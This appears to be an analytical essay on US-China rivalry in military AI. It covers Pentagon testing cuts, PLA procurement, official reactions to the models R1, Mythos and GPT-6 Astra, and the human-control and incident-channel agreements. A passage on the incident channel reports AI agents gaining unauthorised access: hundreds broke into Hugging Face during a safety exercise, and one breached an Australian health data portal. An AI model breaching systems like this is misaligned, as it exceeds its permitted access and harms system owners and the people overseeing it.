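North Korea first tested an intercontinental missile in July 2017, 13 years after the first interceptor went into its silo. In hindsight there was time for trials, though nobody could have been sure of that in 2002. Supporters argued that a partly tested defence was better than none. That is reasonable for a weapon that does little harm when it misses, provided leaders do not take more risks because they trust it.

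Bush also had motives besides fear of North Korea. He had promised a missile defence during the 2000 campaign, and his deadline fell in an election year.

### Pressure and caution in China

China's government describes itself as the side that has to catch up. Its 2019 defence white paper said the People's Liberation Army (PLA) still lagged far behind the world's leading armed forces, and warned of the risk of "technology surprise" and a growing technological gap. Xi Jinping has told the PLA to speed up development of unmanned and "intelligentised" forces (those built around AI). A target date for the PLA's modernisation is 2027, its centenary.

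The PLA is buying AI. In 2021 researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined 343 Chinese military contracts related to AI and estimated that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on the technology. In October 2025 Reuters reported on a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A tender shows only what an army hopes to buy, not whether the product arrived, passed its trials or worked.

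In 2024, Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles on military AI and found authors worrying about unreliable systems, poor data, vulnerable networks and inadequate testing. Some of these authors work for institutions that serve the PLA, so their views probably reach decision-makers.

China's official documents also point towards caution. New regulations on testing military equipment, which took effect in February 2022, emphasise trials in near-combat conditions. A Chinese position paper submitted to a United Nations arms control conference in December 2021 called for human control over weapons and warned against using AI to pursue absolute military advantage. The position paper is weaker evidence than the regulations, because a country that is behind benefits from persuading the leading country to slow down.

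PLA commanders may have further reasons to distrust the equipment they receive. In July 2023 the PLA's equipment department publicly asked for reports of procurement corruption dating back to 2017. Li Shangfu, who had run that department before becoming defence minister, was later expelled from the Communist Party for bribery. A general who suspects that somebody bribed an inspector has good reason to demand another test. The PLA has also not fought a major war since 1979, so it has little recent combat experience to check new equipment against.

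China has no public equivalent of GAO's audits or of the American testing office's annual reports. If the PLA fielded a faulty targeting system, outsiders might not hear of it for years. The evidence supports the modest conclusion that Chinese leaders feel pressure to modernise quickly and that their own experts warn them about the risks.

### Is the rival the reason?

Officials usually explain why they are in a hurry, and their explanations vary a good deal:

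| Decision | What officials said about rivals | Other motives |
|---|---|---|
| Missile defence, 2002–2004 | North Korea might soon have a long-range missile | A campaign promise |
| Replicator, 2023 | China had greater numbers | Drone warfare in Ukraine |
| Cut to the testing office, 2025 | Nothing | Savings and faster delivery |
| AI strategy, January 2026 | The United States must keep its lead over adversaries | Fast progress by American AI companies |
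| Order to revise the autonomy rules, June 2026 | Competitors deploy AI with little oversight | Bureaucracy under earlier presidents |
| Autonomous Warfare Command, September 2026 | Little in the reported announcement | Cheap drones and the cost of traditional weapons |

In the AI strategy, Hegseth claims that the United States is ahead and attributes the race to innovation by American companies. He does not claim that a rival has made a breakthrough. A government can therefore hurry because new products are appearing at home, even when no foreign advance has alarmed it. In the simplest race models, by contrast, a large and visible lead allows the leader to take more care.

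If fear of China's AI were the main cause, the rush should be greatest for weapons that matter in a war with China. Replicator fits this prediction fairly well. The cut to the testing office does not, since it affected weapons of every kind, including many with no AI. The January strategy fits it partly, because it sets nearly the same timetable for office software as for drone swarms.

The war in Ukraine is a stronger explanation for the push towards drones. The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) cites an estimate that drones account for about 70% of Russian casualties. An American general could conclude from this that his forces need cheap drones quickly, even if China had none. But the Ukraine and China explanations partly overlap, because American planners can also see from the war what a Chinese drone force might do to them.

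The desire to save money explains less of the cuts to the military testing office than it first appears to. The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* notes that Hegseth claimed to be saving $300 million while billions were being added to the defence budget, and predicts that faulty weapons will cost far more than the claimed saving. Domestic politics seems at least as important. Trump and Hegseth both present their AI policies as a break with the bureaucracy of earlier administrations, and Hegseth's AI strategy also attacks diversity programmes.

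Companies that sell drones and software gain from quick orders, which gives them a strong reason to talk about China. But in early 2026 Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon responded with coercive measures against the company.

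Public statements can mislead, because officials may exaggerate a foreign threat to win money or stay silent about one to protect intelligence. Fear of a rival appears to be one cause of the American hurry, and Replicator probably would not have happened without it. The case that this fear caused the cut to the testing office is weak.

### Commanders and combat as testers

Armies also have a strong reason to resist bad weapons, since their own soldiers must rely on them. Pentagon officials who want speed have kept some checks for this reason. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 order to speed up approval of defences against drones. Under the order, commanders must count delay as a risk, and they may use a system under temporary approval if tests suggest that the danger is low or manageable. Some testing is therefore still done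 before a system is used, though part of the paperwork is left until afterwards.

The rules for software written with AI are stricter. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, developers must treat AI-written code as unverified and put it through reviews and security tests similar to those for human-written code. A person must approve any AI-generated change that affects safety or security. These rules took effect in September 2026, eight months after Hegseth called for an end to blockers.

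Defenders of early fielding also argue that use is the best test. The war in Ukraine revealed much that trials had missed. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that many small American drones had proved expensive, prone to faults and easy for Russian forces to jam. Ukrainian units often did better with simpler drones, and they could get new software within days or weeks of sending a complaint to a manufacturer.

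Arithmetic supports part of this argument. If a fault appears once in 1,000 uses, a trial of 100 flights has about a 10% chance of revealing it, while 3,000 combat flights have a 95% chance. Frequent updates also make long trials less useful. If a trial takes six months and a new software version arrives every month, the army will be several versions ahead by the time it gets the results. GAO, which wants more rigorous testing, has itself recommended that the Pentagon test in repeated rounds and collect users' opinions throughout.

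Learning by use works for a cheap drone because an army can lose one and fix the next. It works poorly for a missile defence system, which may have only one chance to work, and it would be reckless for software that advises on nuclear warnings. Learning by use also requires a war, and the enemy learns at the same time. A drone that performs well against Russian jamming may fail against Chinese jamming, and an update that fixes one fault can introduce another.

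Somebody must also be willing to report that a system has failed. Owen West and Max Strasiser, who lead the effort to create the Autonomous Warfare Command, have promised to judge systems by competitions, exercises and combat, and not to declare them "ready on paper". The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that one task force is responsible for the operational testing, training and deployment of these systems. A unit that both tests a drone and has orders to deploy it quickly may find it hard to report that the drone has failed. West and Strasiser have set a date by which the command must be ready but, as MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* notes, they have not specified when operational testing will begin.

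## Government reactions to the AI advances of 2025 and 2026

Officials who rush a weapon into service rarely name a particular foreign advance as the reason, so the cause of their haste is hard to establish. Three AI models allow a more direct test because each appeared on a known date. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In September 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" on its own cyber risk scale.

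R1 was a Chinese advance, so the rival whose reaction matters is the United States, where officials testify in public and talk to newspapers. The other two advances were American, and China's government, which had the most reason to worry about them, reveals much less.

Timing alone is weak evidence that one event was a reaction to another. The day after DeepSeek released R1, President Trump hosted technology executives as they announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres. The companies had been preparing the plan for months, so it was not the quick answer to DeepSeek that it appeared to be.

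### DeepSeek's R1

R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in written steps before it answers. In DeepSeek's own tests, it roughly matched o1, a model OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone could run it on their own computers.

The military importance of DeepSeek's R1 was indirect. Chinese forces could install it on closed networks without depending on a foreign company, and American officials had to reconsider how far ahead the United States was. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek was supporting China's military and intelligence operations.

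The United States had some warning. DeepSeek had shown a preview of R1 in November 2024, and in December it published V3, the model it built R1 on. But public alarm began on 27 January, a week after the release, when the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry, though he also said cheaper AI could be a good thing. The investor Marc Andreessen had already called it AI's "Sputnik moment".

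The first official responses to DeepSeek were bans on using it. The US Navy told its personnel to avoid it, and within about two weeks Taiwan, Australia and several South Korean ministries had restricted it on official devices. They were mainly worried about where users' data would go.

The United States then tightened its export controls on chips. At a Senate hearing on 29 January, Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, complained that DeepSeek had relied on Nvidia's chips and said this had to end. In April the government began to require a licence for selling China the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. Nvidia said officials had justified the rule by citing the risk that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers. The United States had been tightening such controls since 2022, so it might have restricted the H20 even if DeepSeek had not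 released R1.

The tightening did not last. Trump agreed in July to let H20 sales to China resume, and in December he said Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes this easing as part of a wider effort by both governments to calm their trade dispute. The US government would have been very unlikely to offer China better chips within a year if it had expected China to make a decisive military breakthrough.

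### Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos had a clearer military use. It and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found software flaws that experts had missed for decades (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), and spies could use such flaws to break into foreign networks. Anthropic at first gave only selected organisations access to Mythos, so that they could fix flaws before similar models spread.

Foreign governments could have known about Mythos from late March, when Fortune reported its existence after a leak. But without access, they had to judge it largely by what Anthropic and a few outside testers said.

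The American government was the quickest to react visibly. Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then head of the central bank, had summoned bank executives to discuss Anthropic's Mythos model. Bessent warned that AI could be used to attack American banks on a large scale. Axios reported that the National Security Agency, which gathers signals intelligence, was using Mythos even though the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic.

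China's most visible response was diplomatic. Trump visited Beijing in mid-May, about five weeks after the announcement, and the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI. According to aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the talks promised to end a two-year freeze in direct contact between the two governments on AI safety.

Mythos may have made these talks more urgent, but Trump had agreed in 2025 to visit Beijing, and officials described a broader purpose. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reports that Bessent wanted to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors". Both governments feared misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs, according to SCMP's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman spoke of promoting AI's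 development and improving its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments could have had these aims without China fearing that Mythos would soon change the balance of military power.

In CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), Bessent also justified the talks by saying the United States was "in the lead". This matches some of the race models, in which the side that is ahead can show restraint. His remark also suggests that American interest in the talks might fade if China caught up.

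### GPT-6 Astra

A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. A military using such a model would still need access to the target network and some idea of what to damage, but might need far fewer skilled hackers.

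Rival governments had about four weeks' public notice. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra would reach this level, and on 1 September it confirmed that the model had. Two days later OpenAI began a limited release, with safeguards that made the public version refuse advanced requests about cyberattacks.

Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September to discuss trade and AI, as The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) reports. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The governments had already agreed in May to hold a dialogue, so Astra cannot have prompted that decision.

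On 25 September the US and China announced a new channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Here too, breaches by AI agents are a better explanation than fear of Astra's military power. In July, during a safety exercise, almost 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy analyst Paul Triolo names unauthorised access of this kind as a likely reason to send an alert.

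On 16 November, the US Commerce Department imposed the next restriction on China, limiting remote access to advanced chips because Chinese organisations had been able to rent computing power in foreign data centres instead of buying the hardware. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that two Chinese ministries objected.

In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Spying allegations connected with Nvidia had also revived the argument over chip sales. The leading state is therefore trying to preserve its lead, as Burdette and Demelash would expect, but the new rules do this through licensing rather than military force.

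| Date | Advance it followed | Type of response | What happened | Reason officials gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | R1 | Funding | Companies announced Stargate with Trump | American leadership; the plan was older than R1 |
| January–February 2025 | R1 | Restricted access | The US Navy and several foreign governments restricted DeepSeek | Security risks in DeepSeek itself |
| April 2025 | R1 | Export controls | The United States required licences for H20 chips, then relented | Chinese supercomputers; Lutnick had earlier named DeepSeek |
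| During 2025 | R1 | Military adoption | Chinese military tenders asked for DeepSeek models | The tenders named the models |
| April 2026 | Mythos | Restricted access | Anthropic limited access, and American officials warned banks | Cyberattacks; the meeting with banks concerned Mythos |
| April 2026 | Mythos | Military adoption | The National Security Agency used it, according to Axios | None in public |
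| May 2026 | Mythos | Diplomacy | The United States and China agreed to hold talks | Misuse by non-state actors, and AI governance |
| September 2026 | Astra | Restricted access | OpenAI limited the model's cyber abilities | The company's own safety rules |
| September 2026 | Astra | Diplomacy | The two governments announced an incident channel | Shared risks and serious incidents |
| November 2026 | Astra | Export controls | The United States restricted remote use of chips | Chinese access to computing power |
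| After all three | – | Sabotage or force | No publicly known case | – |

Few of these responses can be confidently traced to fear that a rival would soon win a war. They are most clearly linked to concerns about DeepSeek's handling of data and the danger of cyberattacks on banks. Military enthusiasm for AI also didn't depend on Mythos, since Hegseth's order to hurry came three months before it.

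### Four to seven months behind

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated that two leading Chinese open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as R1.

A lag this short gives the trailing state a reason to wait. If it applied to Mythos, which Anthropic announced in early April, Chinese developers would match the model between early August and early November. A sabotage operation might take that long to prepare, and at best it would remove an advantage that was about to disappear. Former White House official Chris McGuire says in VOA's report that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up. He thinks this makes cooperation harder, but the same belief should also make an attack less attractive.

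The state with the more advanced AI is under pressure to use its advantage before losing it. If American hackers use Mythos to find a flaw in a Chinese network, they may have only a few months to exploit it before a Chinese model finds the same flaw and somebody repairs it.

The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. Suppose the best models can complete tasks twice as long every four months, and China stays six months behind. When the American model can do work that takes an expert 16 hours, the Chinese model can do 5.7 hours' worth. A year later the figures are 128 hours and 45 hours. The ratio is the same, but if some important operation takes an expert 100 hours, only the American model can now do it, and China may feel less secure.

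The estimate covers only part of the rivalry. Developers in both countries have unreleased models, so the best secret systems could be closer together or further apart than the public ones. A model that is better at breaking into computers may be no better at finding submarines. Bessent believes China is "probably many years behind" in making chips, although he has an interest in saying so because he is defending American export policy. If he is right, China could still match each new model within months but might struggle to run as many copies of it.

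Uncertainty about the size of a lead matters more when the lead is short. If a government thinks it is four months behind and its estimate is off by three months, it could be one month behind or seven. The same error would make little difference if it thought it was ten years behind.

### Promises to keep people in control

In November 2024, two months before R1, the first of the three models, appeared, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not explain how either side would put this principle into practice. According to Arms Control Today, nuclear-armed states still have no agreed definitions of human control and no way to hold each other to account.

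Trump and Xi may have extended the principle when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with "SI" (super intelligence), the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. In the Chinese account carried by Global Times, Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control.

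Bessent also described the agreement both as covering "any military decisions" and as covering only "major military actions". The first description would seem to forbid a ship's defences from firing automatically at an incoming missile, but the second probably would not. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments have yet to decide what counts as major, or how much human participation is enough. The Pentagon, meanwhile, predicts in its own doctrine that it may need completely autonomous systems.

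Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to decide faster than its enemies. He shared the worry about automation bias. He also said that experts still lack concrete scenarios for how an AI error might start or prolong a war, which makes it hard to set clear limits.

### A channel without public rules

The White House and the Chinese government announced the September incident channel in nearly identical statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. The Americans wrote "SI incidents" where the Chinese wrote "AI incidents". Both governments promised another exchange of views in or by November.

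Two months later, it was still unclear how the channel would work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements did not say who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Triolo thinks each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two sides must then agree on which incidents are serious enough to report to each other. A Chinese commentary, 华尔街见闻's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, adds that the two sides need a deadline for alerts and some consequence for failing to send them. It says people involved on the Chinese side blamed a lack of time in September for leaving such details until November.

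*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the November talks to cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep human judgment in command. A Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, says both sides had confirmed the meeting for 27 November. Public reports do not show whether it took place. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen that month, separately from the planned meeting of officials.

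The earlier round of talks, in Geneva in May 2024, gives reason for caution. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift export controls. In 2026 the talks were led by the same officials who negotiate on trade. That gives them the authority to make a deal, but it also makes it easy for a dispute over chips to hold up an agreement about accidents. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described the disputes over AI chips and export controls as unresolved after the Shenzhen summit.

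### The proposed military hotline

Experts from the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have proposed stricter arrangements. They have held an unofficial dialogue on AI and security since October 2019, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

They are particularly worried about a cyberattack on a nuclear command network. BOL News describes their scenario, a kind of flash war in which one country mistakes an automatic response by the other's defensive AI for a deliberate attack and retaliates.

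Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposes that only people should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University suggests similar rules and a shared definition of "meaningful human control". He also wants a military hotline for AI incidents, so that one side could tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

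Such a message would be most useful if it were true and the other side believed it. A state that had launched a deliberate attack would have reason to call it an accident, so a state reporting a real accident might need to offer some proof, such as shutting down the system while the two sides talked. Experts doubt that the existing channel between the two armed forces would work well in a fast crisis. Neither government has formally adopted the proposals.

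### Trump's refusal to slow down

Trump may have accepted the incident channel because warnings about accidents do not require either country to slow its AI research. When he and Xi agreed on it in September, Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Rendall and colleagues quote his claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

He repeated the point in Shenzhen. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes him as opposing "anything to control or stifle" the technology and calling it "almost completely good" despite some "bad elements". His remarks fit the type of government in the race models that sees little shared danger and accelerates regardless of what its rival does. Bessent sees no conflict between this competition and the promise to keep people in charge of military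 decisions.

American enthusiasm for a race began before these advances. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to reach AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. R1 later gave supporters of that idea a new argument.

Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. In July 2026 Xi said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and he has encouraged developing countries to use open-source models. He may be sincere, but this position also suits China, which is slightly behind and would benefit if the technology spread. Nothing he said publicly suggests that China planned to stop an American project by force.

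### What these cases cannot rule out

None of the three advances was clearly decisive in war. R1 narrowed a gap in general ability, while Mythos and Astra mainly improved cyber operations. Neither the United States nor China had an obvious reason to think it could no longer retaliate with nuclear weapons. Supporters of MAIM would expect sabotage only when a rival seemed close to dominance, so the calm after these models is little evidence for or against their theory. Astra was also released recently, and a government might need more time to agree on a new military programme.

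Covert action is the largest gap in the record. Stuxnet had been operating for at least a year before security researchers discovered it in 2010. Suppose an analyst saw a 10% chance that a government had secretly sabotaged a rival's AI project, and a 20% chance that any such sabotage would become public within a year. After a year without news, the chance of sabotage would still be about 8%. A missile strike on a data centre would be much harder to hide, so the lack of any report of one is good evidence that neither government responded to these models with open force.
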